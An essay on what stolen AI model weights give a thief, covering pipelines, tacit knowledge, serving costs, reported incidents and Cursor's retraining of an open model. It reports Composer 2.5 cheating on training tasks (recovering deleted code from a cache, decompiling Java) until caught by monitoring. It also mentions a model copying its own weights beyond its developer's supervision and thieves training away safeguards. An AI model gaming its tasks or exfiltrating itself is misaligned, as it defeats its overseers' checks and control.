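# What a thief of AI model weights cannot take: tacit knowledge, training pipelines and teams

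## What does a thief get with the weights, and why might that not be enough?

The weights of an AI model are the numbers it acquires in training. A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a long fixed sequence of arithmetic, mostly multiplications of big tables of numbers. The weights fill those tables and determine how the model turns a question into an answer. A file of a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a portable drive. Anyone who copies the file and has suitable computers and software can run a model that behaves like the original.

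Frontier models, the most capable at any given time, are expensive to make. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by an international group of experts, closed models (those whose developers keep the weights private) cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, so they attract anyone from amateur hackers to governments. A successful thief would get the weights without paying to develop the model.

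A common reply is that the weights are worth less to a thief than this comparison suggests. The maker also has the training data, the code, the machines and a team that knows how to use them, and will use them to build the next model. A thief with only the weights has one finished model. Whether the reply is right depends on what the weights contain and leave out, and on what the thief wants to do.

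### How a developer makes a frontier model

Development runs through four steps, which overlap and which a developer repeats for each new model.

Pre-training comes first. Engineers choose an architecture, the layout of the calculation: how many layers it has, how wide they are, how they connect. They collect text, computer code and images in very large quantities, filter the collection and cut the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The weights start out as random numbers. The model then guesses the next token in a passage, a program measures how far off the guess was, and the same program moves every weight a little in the direction that would have made the error smaller. For a single weight *w* the rule in its simplest form is

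w(new) = w(old) − η × g

where *g* is the slope of the error with respect to that weight and η, the learning rate, is a small number that the engineers set. In practice they refine the rule with an optimiser. A widely used one, Adam, keeps two running averages for every weight, one of *g* and one of its square, and sets the size of each step from them. After a great many steps the result is a base model, which continues any text plausibly and does little else reliably.

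Post-training makes the base model useful by further adjusting the same weights. Engineers train it on examples of good answers. People compare pairs of answers, and the training favours the kind they prefer. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts practice tasks, such as programming problems, a grader (often another program) marks each attempt, and the training strengthens whatever led to high marks. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a study from the policy research organisation RAND, that such techniques can bring large jumps in capability without the expense of retraining the model from scratch.

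Alongside training, staff test the model by setting it problems, looking for failures and dangerous abilities, and comparing versions. The tests don't change the weights, but the team uses the results to choose which version to keep and what to try next. The last step is serving, or inference, which means running the finished model for users. It needs software that spreads the model over many chips, and usually a harness, the program around the model that gives it tools, memory and instructions.

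| Step | What reaches the weight file | What stays with the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | The numbers after the last update, whose arrangement gives away much of the architecture | Data and filters, training code, settings, the optimiser's running averages, records of abandoned runs |
| Post-training | Further shifts in the same numbers | Example answers, human ratings, practice tasks, graders |
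| Testing | Nothing directly | Test problems, results, the staff's reading of them |
| Serving | Nothing, apart from lower-precision copies | Inference software, harness, chips, records of use |

A thief can recover a little of the right-hand column from the weights file, mostly about the model's architecture and little about how its makers arrived there. Each training step makes a small change to the weights and discards the example that caused it, so nobody can simply replay the training from the finished weights. In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a short blog post on attackers' motives, Banerjee judges that the weights reveal the architecture and little else. The exception Banerjee allows is a model trained on the developer's internal documents, since an attacker might get trade secrets by asking it. A commenter on the post doubted that frontier models hold such material, and added that a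 bare list of numbers reveals less than a saved program object with its structure intact. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues concede in a footnote that access to weights can reveal some of the algorithmic innovations behind them.

### What stays behind, and how hard it is to replace

Some of the missing items matter much more than others. The optimiser's state, which for Adam is two running averages per weight, takes up about twice the space of the weights and matters only to someone who wants to continue the same training run without disruption. People who adapt published models routinely start those averages from zero, and a thief could do the same.

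Lacking the developer's data, code, practice tasks and graders is a more serious problem for the thief. A grader determines what counts as success, and a carelessly designed one trains a model to produce wrong answers that pass the check. But these things are files too, so a thief may be able to take them along with the weights. Banerjee remarks that an attacker good enough to steal the weights has probably taken many of the developer's algorithmic secrets as well. Assuming that the thief takes only the weights is therefore generous to the defender.

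Records of failed experiments are easy to overlook because the finished model doesn't show how many there were. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recount that the Chinese developer DeepSeek reported $5.6 million of computing for the final training run of its V3 model. DeepSeek stated that this left out earlier research and ablation experiments, in which engineers remove one component at a time to learn what it contributes. Outside analysts put the company's total spending on hardware at well over $500 million. That hardware serves many projects, so comparing the two figures doesn't show how much DeepSeek spent on failed experiments. Still, the final run clearly used only a small part of the resources DeepSeek needed to design and train the model.

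A team's knowledge is partly explicit, meaning its members can write it down and hand it over in documents or code, and partly tacit, meaning they have not written it down and perhaps cannot. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi gave the idea of tacit knowledge its best-known form in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966): "we can know more than we can tell." His example was that we can recognize a face among thousands without being able to say how.

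The sociologist Harry Collins later divided tacit knowledge into three kinds in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010). Relational tacit knowledge is knowledge that people could write down but haven't, because they keep it secret or never noticed that others lacked it. Somatic tacit knowledge is held in the body, like the ability to balance on a bicycle. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a group, and a person learns it only by taking part, as a cyclist learns the unwritten rules of traffic in a particular city. Collins had come to the subject in the early 1970s, when he followed British laboratories that were trying to copy a new laser design. None managed it from published papers alone, and those that succeeded had been in contact with someone whose laser worked.

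Somatic knowledge hardly matters in AI development, since the work happens at keyboards. If an engineer remembers that a certain data filter once ruined a run, but nobody logged it, that knowledge is relational. A research group's shared sense of which small early results deserve ten thousand chips is closer to the collective kind. A thief can get relational knowledge once somebody writes it down or talks, but can acquire collective knowledge only by joining such a group or developing one. Nobody has measured how much of frontier AI know-how is relational and how much is collective.

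A thief may also lack the machines and customers needed to profit from a model. The economist David Teece called these complementary assets, meaning the things an owner needs besides the invention itself to profit from it. One case in the 1986 article that made the idea known was the British company EMI, which brought the CT scanner to market in the early 1970s. Within a decade it lost the business to firms such as General Electric that had the training, servicing and sales networks hospitals needed. For an AI model, the equivalents are chips, data centres, inference software and paying customers.

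Absorptive capacity, a term from a 1990 article by Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal, is an organisation's ability to recognise the value of outside knowledge, take it in and apply it. It depends on what the organisation already knows. A company with its own polymer laboratory may gain a great deal from a rival's polymer patent that would be of little use to a company with no chemists. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues similarly write that a stolen AI training recipe has value only for someone with the computing power, data and engineers to carry it out, though a thief without them could still sell it to somebody better equipped.

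This last idea complicates the reply that opened the section. The lack of a pipeline would most hamper criminal groups and small states with no serious AI programme. A rival developer that already trains large models has its own data, code, graders and staff, so after stealing the weights it would lack only the know-how that the victim has and it does not.

### Four things a thief may want

Some thieves want to run the model themselves to write software, search for security holes, or watch a population. A spy agency that obtained an unreleased model would have an ability that nobody could buy. Others might sell the weights, or publish them out of conviction, which lets other people run the model. Banerjee lists both, as well as the odder case in which the model itself is the thief and copies its own weights to a computer where its developer cannot supervise it.

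Other thieves want to alter the model. Banerjee's main example is further training that strips out the safeguards, leaving a model that helps with weapons development or mass surveillance on request. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that thieves face none of the reputational, legal or commercial pressures that give a company reason to deploy its models safely. Thieves may also want to teach the model a new language or specialty, and for that they start to need good data.

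A more ambitious thief wants to build a better model, using the stolen one as a starting point or a teacher. The most ambitious thief wants to keep pace with the leader, and so must go on building better models for as long as the leader improves.

Running the model requires the weights file, chips and software, while keeping pace requires nearly everything in the right-hand column of the table, continuously renewed.

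### The argument, step by step

Put in order, the case that stolen weights are of limited use goes like this.

1. The weight file holds the result of training and little of the means. This concerns building a successor and keeping pace, since a thief who only wants to run the model has no use for the means.
2. Running a frontier model well, for many users or agents at once, takes chips, inference software and a harness that the thief may not have. This concerns running.
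3. Removing a model's safeguards is cheap, but making it more capable takes good practice tasks, good graders and people who can tell progress from noise. This concerns altering, and it concedes the form of altering that people fear most.
4. Building a better model takes a training pipeline and a team, and part of what the team knows is tacit. This concerns building a successor.
5. The thief cannot quickly steal, buy, hire or reinvent the pipeline and the know-how. This concerns building a successor and keeping pace.
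6. The frontier moves fast, so any single model soon falls behind. This concerns keeping pace.

A thief who takes only the weights can use one model for a time, but does not gain the developer's ability to produce the next ones.

The conclusion is only about whether a thief could rival the developer. It doesn't address what a criminal or a government might do with a copy next week, so a critic of lax security can accept every premise and still object. Even the claim about rivalry depends on a weak assumption, that the thief cannot get what the file lacks from somewhere else. Much of it may be within the thief's reach, because code can leak, engineers can change employers, and a capable enough model might do some of the engineering itself.

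Some measurements support the claim that the frontier moves fast. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for language models to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. At that rate, a developer that didn't improve its methods for a year would need nearly three times as much computing as one that kept improving them. But the data stop in 2023, and an average over many models is weak evidence of how long a particular stolen model would stay useful.

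### Where the main positions differ

Several writers value the weights much more highly than this argument does. *Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024), which proposes licensing frontier models roughly as the American aviation regulator certifies aircraft, treats having the weights as functionally equivalent to having trained the model. It notes that the largest training investment in 2017 was about $600,000, while by 2024 the most capable models cost over a hundred million dollars. Salvador concludes that regulation has to begin early in development, because a check at release comes too late for a model that has already been stolen. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024) argues that the weights embody the costly prerequisites of training, namely computing, prepared data and algorithmic work. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) says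 that a thief of weights can replicate a model's capabilities and skip the underlying research.

These verdicts are not independent. Sella Nevo and Dan Lahav are co-authors of both *Securing AI Model Weights* and *AI Security Priorities*, and Gekker, Lahav and Omer Nevo work for Irregular, a company that sells security testing to AI developers, as the paper discloses. These ties are no reason to think the verdicts wrong, and the claims about running and altering a model are close to obvious, since a copy does what the original does. But although the stolen copy is "functionally equivalent" to the original, a thief who wants to build a successor lacks the pipeline and experienced team that the developer has from training the model.

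Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, a group that overlaps with both of those papers, distinguish stolen weights from stolen algorithmic insights. In their account, stolen weights give an adversary a model to run and fine-tune immediately, with no further research. A stolen algorithmic insight, meaning a technique or piece of design know-how that makes AI systems better or cheaper to build, gives a "generative advantage" because the thief can apply it to one model after another. Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the post-training method in which people's ratings shape the model's answers. Someone who had stolen it before publication would have had no model to run, but could have improved every language model they trained afterwards. For this reason, they consider certain insights, in some respects, more strategically valuable than any single model.

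The contrast supports the argument, with two reservations. First, it is conceptual: the RAND team drew on a workshop and follow-up interviews with 20 specialists, and did not try to measure what any given theft would be worth. Second, the same study undercuts the idea that the missing know-how is mostly tacit. According to the study, some of the most valuable insights are compact enough to leak in an overheard phone call, such as the attention mechanism at the heart of the transformer, the architecture of today's language models. A large training pipeline, with its tens of thousands of lines of code, is harder to steal, but it isn't tacit knowledge either.

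Banerjee comes closest to stating the argument from the thief's side. Banerjee argues that a state that stole a model could not make money by selling public access to it, because it would lack the developer's chips and economies of scale, and that it would learn little about how to do AI research. Other states might pay $100 million or more for the file, but Banerjee doubts that it would be worth so much while openly published models trail the frontier by only a couple of months. Banerjee describes the post as hastily written and gives no evidence for these judgements, so it is useful mainly as an overview of the possibilities. The most important of these is an exception to the argument. If a developer has an unreleased model that greatly speeds up AI research, a thief could use the copy for its own research and perhaps overtake the victim. Running the model would then be a way of building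 a successor, and the four aims would be harder to separate.

Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House of Representatives' select committee on China, has gone further than any of these writers. Alper's *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, a Reuters report in French translation, describes letters Khanna sent to the heads of five American AI companies in the autumn of 2026. He warned that China could wipe out the American lead with one click by stealing an advanced model's weights. Keeping pace is the aim for which the weights alone are least sufficient. The theft could erase the lead at first, but to keep up China would also need the means to match the next American model.

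### Has anyone stolen frontier weights?

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented case of model weight theft as of December 2025, though it cited research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated attackers. Some nine months later, Alper said more loosely that few cases of stolen weights are known. Victims may also have hidden thefts or failed to notice them.

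The nearest thing to a confirmed theft of weights came in October 2026 at Fireworks AI, a company that runs AI models for other businesses. Greig's (2026) *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* reported that criminals got in twice that month, the second time through an outside cloud provider that hosted the company's research machines, and reached datasets and "other AI-related data". UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks*, relaying Bloomberg, mentioned partially created AI models. Inc. Russia reported that Fireworks itself had listed model weights among the compromised data. None of these accounts identifies the models. Since Fireworks specialises in giving developers access to openly available models, the most likely candidates are customers' adapted versions of those, and nothing suggests that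 a frontier developer's closed weights were among them.

Other recent cases involve distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. This copies the other model's behaviour, but its weights never leave the developer's servers. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that in September 2026 American agencies accused six AI firms based in China of distilling Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok on a large scale. In a joint report that November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models.

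In October the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer on a charge of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. OpenAI said it had "no indications" that he had improperly accessed or removed weights, source code or customer data (Tucker, 2026, *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device*). The Justice Department said the room was regularly used to discuss proprietary research and product plans (Information Age, *OpenAI worker arrested after recording device found in office*). His lawyer called the allegations out of character and pointed out that prosecutors had charged him only under a recording statute, not with stealing trade secrets (Mint, *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies*). If the allegation is true, an employee of a frontier developer tried to record its conversations.

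No theft of frontier weights is known, so nobody can check the argument against a thief's actual results. The available evidence comes from comparable cases: developers who started from models others had trained, organisations that kept their weights but lost their staff, and weapons programmes that worked from someone else's design.

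## Can a thief run a stolen model as well as its maker does?

The argument's second premise was that running a frontier model well takes chips, software and a harness that a thief may lack. Outsiders can test this because several developers publish the weights of very large models, which other companies then try to run. Those companies have an easier job than a thief, who might have only the weights. An open-weight model also comes with a description of its architecture, the file that splits text into tokens, sample code and often engineers who answer questions.

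Sella Nevo of RAND thinks a thief would have little trouble running a stolen model. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, he said that the thief would need to know the exact architecture and have some machine-learning skill, but called these "fairly small potatoes" compared with the cost of producing the weights. A thief with that knowledge and skill can also train away the model's safeguards at little cost.

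### Working out the architecture

Each table in a weight file normally has a name and a size, and an engineer can infer much of the model's design from them. The table that turns tokens into numbers has one row for each token in the model's vocabulary, and its number of columns is the model's width. The number of repeating groups of tables is the number of layers. If every layer contains hundreds of small tables of identical shape, the model is almost certainly a mixture of experts, in which each layer holds many sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. Kimi K2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, has 384 experts and a trillion weights, and uses about 32 billion of those weights for each token.

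A thief can't tell from the sizes of the weight tables how many experts should process each token, how the model keeps track of word order, or which activation function (a simple operation between the big multiplications) it applies. In a forum thread, *How useful could stolen AI model weights be without knowing the architecture*, one contributor suggested trying the standard activation functions in turn and running benchmarks to see which works best. The thief can also test guesses by measuring how well the model predicts ordinary text, which a badly assembled model does poorly. If ten settings are unknown and each has five plausible values, there are nearly ten million combinations. But if each correct guess improves the predictions a little, the thief can find the settings one at a time in about fifty trials.

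Another contributor was less sure and estimated that the work would take anywhere from many person-months to millions of person-years, depending on how many unpublished inventions the architecture contains. This contributor recalled that outsiders needed a fair amount of effort to get Google's open-weight Gemma model working, even with a paper describing it and a faulty implementation to start from. Both answers are guesses, and only the developers know how far their closed models depart from published designs. Contributors also expected a thief to have part of the code, which would make the work much easier.

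### Getting the same answers from the same weights

Slightly wrong code may still run, so a thief can have a damaged copy of a model without knowing it. *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026) describes how this happened to Nvidia with a published model, DeepSeek V4 Pro. One component of Nvidia's serving program, TensorRT-LLM, was written for models 4,096 numbers wide, but this one is 7,168 wide. When Nvidia's engineers got an error message about the mismatch, they removed the check that produced it. For over a week the program ran without crashing but produced invalid output, until the benchmarking team traced the fault and submitted a fix.

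Differences between commercial hosts show how common smaller faults are. In August 2025 Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, ran OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b on competition mathematics problems, 32 times with each host. Willison (2025) reported in *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* that six hosts had a median score of 93.3%, Amazon had 83.3%, Microsoft's Azure 80.0%, and a host called CompactifAI 36.7%. CompactifAI sells heavily compressed versions of models, which probably explains its result. Azure was running an old version of vLLM, a widely used open-source serving program, which ignored the request for high reasoning effort and used medium instead. By 20 August, five days after Willison's first report, Azure and Groq had reached 93.3%, while Amazon had fallen to 80.0%.

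Tool use breaks more easily than question answering because the model has to write each request to a tool in an exact format. *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025) explains that Moonshot released a test, the K2 Vendor Verifier, after finding that Kimi K2 performed inconsistently from one host to another. Moonshot also sells access to the model, so it benefits when other hosts look unreliable, but an engineer working with vLLM ran the test independently and got worse results than Moonshot's complaint suggested. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* reports that Moonshot's own service made 1,286 successful tool calls on the 4,000 test requests, while the same model on vLLM made 218.

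The weights were fine, but vLLM mishandled the text around the conversation. It dropped the marker that opens the assistant's turn, so the model continued the user's message instead of replying to it. It also turned empty messages into a stray piece of code that disrupted the model's output. Its parser discarded valid requests whose labels differed slightly from Moonshot's format. After repairs the count rose to about 1,000, but 318 requests were still malformed. Many of these were calls to tools that had appeared earlier in the conversation but were no longer available. Moonshot's service prevents such calls with a component named the Enforcer, which restricts the model to the tools listed in the current request, and vLLM had no equivalent.

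Moonshot's engineers explained the faults and changed their published files, but the maker of a stolen model would not help a thief this way. The engineer also knew something was wrong because Moonshot had published its own results. EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier* describes the method as replaying the official prompts on another host and comparing that host's responses with Moonshot's. If the stolen model is on public sale, a thief could buy access and make the same comparison. With an unreleased model, the thief would have nothing to compare against and might mistake a faulty copy for a mediocre model.

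Some gaps remained a year after the first comparison. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that some hosts of gpt-oss-120b scored 22% on a tool-calling test, while a careful installation of the same weights scored 37%. Some hosts of another open-weight model, GLM-5.2, cut answers off before the model had finished reasoning, and those with the tightest limits got half the proper score or less on hard science questions. Companies often accept such losses to save money, but a thief with one important task would have no reason to. Most hosts of DeepSeek V4 Pro were statistically level with Artificial Analysis's own installation, and DeepSeek's service scored only slightly above it. Outsiders who follow a published recipe can therefore come very close to the maker's performance.

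Moonshot's post *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* ends with the line "Weights are open. The knowledge to run them correctly must be too." This knowledge is mostly explicit: temperature settings, message formats and test scripts. A thief who took the maker's serving code would probably have nearly all of it.

### Fitting the model on chips

The weights have to be in the memory of the chips that do the arithmetic. A trillion weights at 8 bits each occupy 1,000 gigabytes, while a chip such as Nvidia's B200 has 192 gigabytes of memory.

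1,000 ÷ 192 ≈ 5.2

Six chips can hold the model. The usual server has eight, with 1,536 gigabytes of memory in total, which leaves about 500 for the calculation. Larger models fit if their developers store the weights at lower precision. DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion weights, which would not fit on such a server at 8 bits each. But DeepSeek released most of them at 4 bits, and Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.0 Methodology* lists one server of eight B200s as the set-up for its reference copy.

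A thief can also use weaker chips. According to vLLM's documentation, DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion weights, runs on one server with eight H20s, which Nvidia cut down to comply with American export rules for China. Moonshot checked its newer test suite on two such servers in about 15 hours. Any government, and many companies and criminal groups, could buy or rent this much hardware.

### Serving many users at once

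One copy of a model on one server can answer a few people well, but serving thousands cheaply is a separate engineering problem. The open-source community has published detailed accounts of its attempts to solve it.

A model handles a request in two phases. In prefill, it reads the whole prompt, and its speed is limited by how fast the chips can compute. In decode, it writes the answer one token at a time and keeps a cache of intermediate results for every token so far, so memory usually runs short before computing power does. Engineers get the most from the chips by running the two phases on separate servers, spreading the model's experts across many chips, and processing hundreds of conversations together. They also have to place the experts carefully, because a few experts get most of the tokens, and if several of those share a chip, the other chips have to wait for it.

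DeepSeek described its own system at the start of March 2025. Two months later, LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reported how the team behind SGLang, an open-source serving program, tried to match it. On 96 H100 chips in 12 servers, with prompts of 2,000 tokens, the team got 22,300 output tokens a second from each server, about five times what SGLang produced when it split the model in a simpler way. The team's system was 20% slower in prefill than DeepSeek's published measurements, or about 6% slower if the work fell evenly on all the experts. In decode it was 6.6% slower, in a test that simulated one of DeepSeek's speed-up techniques without running it. The system took two to five seconds to begin an answer, and the 96 chips limited it to fairly short prompts.

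The SGLang team took only two months, but it had a lot of help. It used DeepSeek's public libraries for moving data between experts, matrix arithmetic and load balancing, and engineers from Nvidia, LinkedIn and several other organisations contributed. The reproduction is good evidence that explicit knowledge about serving can be passed to other teams, but much weaker evidence that a team could reinvent it from the weights. A thief today would not have to, because the libraries are still public, though they would help less if the stolen model had an unusual architecture.

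How well a stolen model runs can depend more on the hardware than on the model. Shan and colleagues measured DeepSeek V4 Pro from the day of its release. The open-source programs ran it on Nvidia's chips at once, but AMD's MI355X produced only one or two tokens a second per user. AMD's engineers raised throughput more than a hundredfold in under a month, mainly by replacing slow general-purpose routines with ones written for the chip. Huawei had support ready on the first day, but DeepSeek had designed the model partly with Huawei's chips in mind. An American developer would not do that, so a Chinese thief with Huawei chips might go through something like AMD's first month, with fewer people free to help.

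### Thirty thousand agents

A thief would need many chips to work on the scale of a leading developer. Anthropic gave one measure of that scale in September 2026. About 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering on its main internal platform at any one time in August, according to Soni's Reuters report, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. Software screened each action before the agent carried it out, and made more than a billion of these screening decisions that month.

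Anthropic doesn't publish the size of its models, so the calculation uses Kimi K2 as a stand-in. LMSYS's *Deploying Kimi K2 with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) ran K2 on 128 H200 chips. Each eight-chip server either read 56,000 prompt tokens a second (7,000 per chip) or wrote 24,000 output tokens a second (3,000 per chip). The servers writing output handled batches of 480 conversations of about 2,100 tokens, apparently on each chip, as in the DeepSeek test. If so, a chip could hold roughly a million tokens of conversation.

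Agents have much longer conversations than that. LMSYS cites reports of inputs between 30,000 and 50,000 tokens, so this estimate uses 40,000. It also assumes that every agent writes without pausing at 20 tokens a second, which Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* (2025) gives as roughly the average speed on DeepSeek's service.

Decode: 30,000 agents × 40,000 tokens ÷ 1,000,000 tokens per chip = 1,200 chips

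Each chip then runs 25 agents that together write 500 tokens a second, far below the 3,000 it reached in the benchmark, so memory sets the limit. A billion actions a month is about 373 a second, and before each one the model has to read the agent's context (prefill), except for whatever it cached from the previous action. The table gives the result for three rates of cache reuse, with chips priced at $2.30 an hour, as LMSYS did. DeepSeek reported the middle rate for its public service.

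| Share of context reused | Prefill chips | Decode chips | Total | Cost per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 210 | 1,200 | 1,410 | $78,000 |
| 56% | 930 | 1,200 | 2,130 | $118,000 |
| None | 2,130 | 1,200 | 3,330 | $184,000 |

Agents mostly reread their own history, so the first row is probably the most realistic. The estimate is crude and could be too low or too high. A frontier model that needed five times as much memory and arithmetic per agent would need 7,000 to 17,000 chips, and longer contexts would raise the number further. Newer hardware would reduce it. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek on GB200 NVL72 with PD and Large Scale EP* (2025) measured 2.7 times as much output per chip on Nvidia's GB200 system as on the H100.

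DeepSeek's service gives a rough check on the number of chips needed. The Decoder reported that over 24 hours in early 2025, DeepSeek's models processed 608 billion input tokens and generated 168 billion output tokens on an average of about 227 servers, or some 1,800 chips, at a cost of $87,072. Thirty thousand agents writing non-stop would produce about 52 billion tokens a day, though each conversation would take up much more memory. A few thousand chips is an ordinary number for a large technology company or a government with a serious AI programme, but out of reach for a criminal group that has to rent openly.

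### The harness

An agent also needs a harness, the software that carries out the model's tool calls and returns the results. A competent programmer can write a basic one in a few days, and complete open-source harnesses are available. The maker's harness may work better, because developers train their models on particular ways of calling tools. Willison warns that small mistakes in following those conventions can cause unpredictable results that are hard to diagnose.

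A thief can learn many of the conventions from the maker's public documentation, or from a harness that customers install on their own computers. An internal platform is harder to copy. Software that runs 30,000 agents has to divide up the work, stop agents from undoing each other's changes and check what they produce, and the weights don't contain that software. A thief could leave out the safety screening, at some risk to its own systems, but would still need the other functions. With only a few dozen agents, people could divide and check the work themselves.

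### Do running costs make the weights less valuable?

In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord considers a future in which developers stop making models much larger than GPT-4 and instead let them compute for longer on each task. His rule of thumb is that ten times more inference is worth about five times more pre-training. If developers raised inference per task a hundredfold, the same chips could run only a hundredth as many copies. A thief of the weights would save the cost of training a GPT-4-class model, which Ord says falls about fourfold each year, but would still have to pay for all the inference. For someone using the model as widely as its maker does, inference would cost much more than training.

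Running a model costs little for a single answer but a lot at the scale of a whole company, so Ord is right that at that scale the weights are only part of the bill. Nevo treated running costs as negligible, at under half a cent per thousand tokens. But 30,000 agents writing 20 tokens a second produce about 19 trillion tokens in a year, which at half a cent per thousand comes to $95 million. That is more than the $78 million that Nevo quotes as an estimate for training GPT-4.

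The argument is much weaker against a state that wants the model for a few valuable jobs. Suppose an intelligence agency sets a thousand agents to look for security holes in the software of one foreign power grid. By the estimate above, they need about 50 to 110 chips, or a few more because the weights take up a larger share of the memory in a small group of chips. If the agency has a hundred hard problems and puts a hundred agents on each, it needs 470 to 1,110 chips, at $26,000 to $61,000 a day. That sum would not deter anyone able to steal a frontier model's weights. Ord allows for this kind of use in his discussion of regulation, where he describes someone raising inference 100,000-fold on a small number of important tasks. Running that much inference at once would take 4,700 to 11,000 chips for a single task, which a large state could still manage for a short time.

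Ord adds that the methods available when he wrote stopped improving results beyond a certain amount of inference, and that getting past that point took substantial work by researchers. Lacking their know-how could limit even a well-equipped state. If the maker trained the model to reason for a long time, the thief gets that ability with the weights, but a method for combining thousands of separate attempts would be in the maker's harness and known to its engineers.

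The case also depends on training costs staying the same, and remarks by DeepSeek's boss, Liang Wenfeng, suggest otherwise. He told investors that he needed 200,000 Huawei 950 chips to train a frontier model but could get only 16,000 from Huawei, according to remarks that leaked in July 2026 and were reported in Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls*. Huawei expected to make 750,000 that year for all of China's AI companies. Liang thought the shortage would last at least three years and called it "basically unsolvable" for now. He had some reason to blame suppliers in front of investors, and Transformer was using his words to argue for tighter export controls, but a developer who needs 200,000 chips to train a model would save a great deal by stealing one already trained.

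Liang's figures are for training, and the estimates here suggest that running a stolen model takes far fewer chips. If a Huawei 950 did the work of an H200, 16,000 of them would be several times as many as 30,000 agents need on a model of K2's size, and roughly enough for a model five times as demanding. DeepSeek would also have to take those chips away from its customers and its own training runs. It might find others, since White House science adviser Michael Kratsios has said that Moonshot trained its K3 model on Nvidia chips smuggled into China or rented in Thailand.

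## How far have developers got by building on models trained by others?

The argument's fourth premise is that building a better model takes a training pipeline and a team, and that part of what the team knows is tacit. Developers test this publicly whenever they take weights that another company has published and train them further. Cursor, an American company that sells a code editor with AI agents, has given one of the fullest accounts of doing this. It launched two programming models in 2026, Composer 2 in March and Composer 2.5 in May, and built both from Kimi K2.5, a trillion-weight model that Moonshot had published early that year.

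### Cursor's recipe

The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how Cursor's research team chose its starting point from three Chinese open-weight models, K2.5, GLM-5 and DeepSeek V3.2. On questions about details of programming libraries that earlier Composer models had needed to look up, K2.5 scored 83%, GLM-5 79% and DeepSeek 69%. DeepSeek did best at keeping track of a file through many edits and at predicting Cursor's private code, which other developers could not have trained on. The team still picked K2.5, for its general strength and because it ran efficiently on Cursor's machines. The team ignored scores on tests of coding agents because it expected reinforcement learning to change those abilities drastically.

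The team next continued pre-training the model on a collection that was mostly code. It used most of the computing on passages of 32,000 tokens, then lengthened them to 256,000, and finished with a short round of worked examples. To test whether this stage was worthwhile, the team gave three copies of a smaller model, Qwen3-Coder, different amounts of it and then trained all three with the same reinforcement learning. The better a copy had become at predicting Cursor's code, the higher the reward it later earned.

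Reinforcement learning was the last stage. The model received tasks such as fixing a bug in a real codebase and worked on them with the tools it would have in Cursor's product. For each task it made several attempts, and each attempt earned a reward *r* that depended on whether the code was correct, concise and well written. The training program compared each attempt with the others on the same task:

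A = r − (average r of the group)

The program then made the choices in an attempt more likely if A was positive and less likely if it was negative. A common version of the method also divides A by the standard deviation of the group's rewards to put all tasks on the same scale, but Cursor's team left that step out. If four attempts all solve the task and earn 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 and 0.99, the last losing 0.01 for a clumsy comment, their values after the division are about +0.58, +0.58, +0.58 and −1.73. The values would be the same if the fourth attempt had failed and earned 0, so training would change the model as much for a clumsy comment as for broken code.

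The team also learned from failed runs. To save time, it did part of the arithmetic with numbers stored in 4 bits. When the chips used fast approximate division to convert numbers into that format, training failed after about a hundred steps. Switching to exact division fixed this. The same shortcut caused no problem in an 8-bit format. An engineer could hardly work this out from the finished weights, but anyone can now read it in the report.

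Composer 2.5 started from the same K2.5 weights and had more training. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* explains that partway through reinforcement learning, the model began to solve most of its practice problems and so stopped learning much from them. Cursor therefore made harder ones, and used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as for Composer 2. In one kind, an agent deletes a feature from a working program, and the model has to rebuild it until the program's original tests pass. The model found ways to cheat. Once it recovered a deleted function's signature (its name and inputs) from a leftover cache file, and another time it decompiled Java code to reconstruct a third party's programming interface. Cursor caught these with monitoring software, and said that training on this scale needs increasing care.

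### What the extra training achieved

Scores in the table are percentages. Figures in brackets come from the model's own maker, and the rest come from Cursor. CursorBench consists of tasks from the coding sessions of Cursor's engineers. Version 3.1 is harder than version 3, so scores on the two are not comparable.

| Model | CursorBench 3 | CursorBench 3.1 | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench |
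|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 36.0 | | 65.1 (73.0) | 47.3 (50.8) |
| Composer 2 | 61.3 | 52.2 | 73.7 | 61.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.9 | | 76.8 | 66.5 (75.1) |
| Composer 2.5 | | 63.2 | 79.8 | 69.3 |
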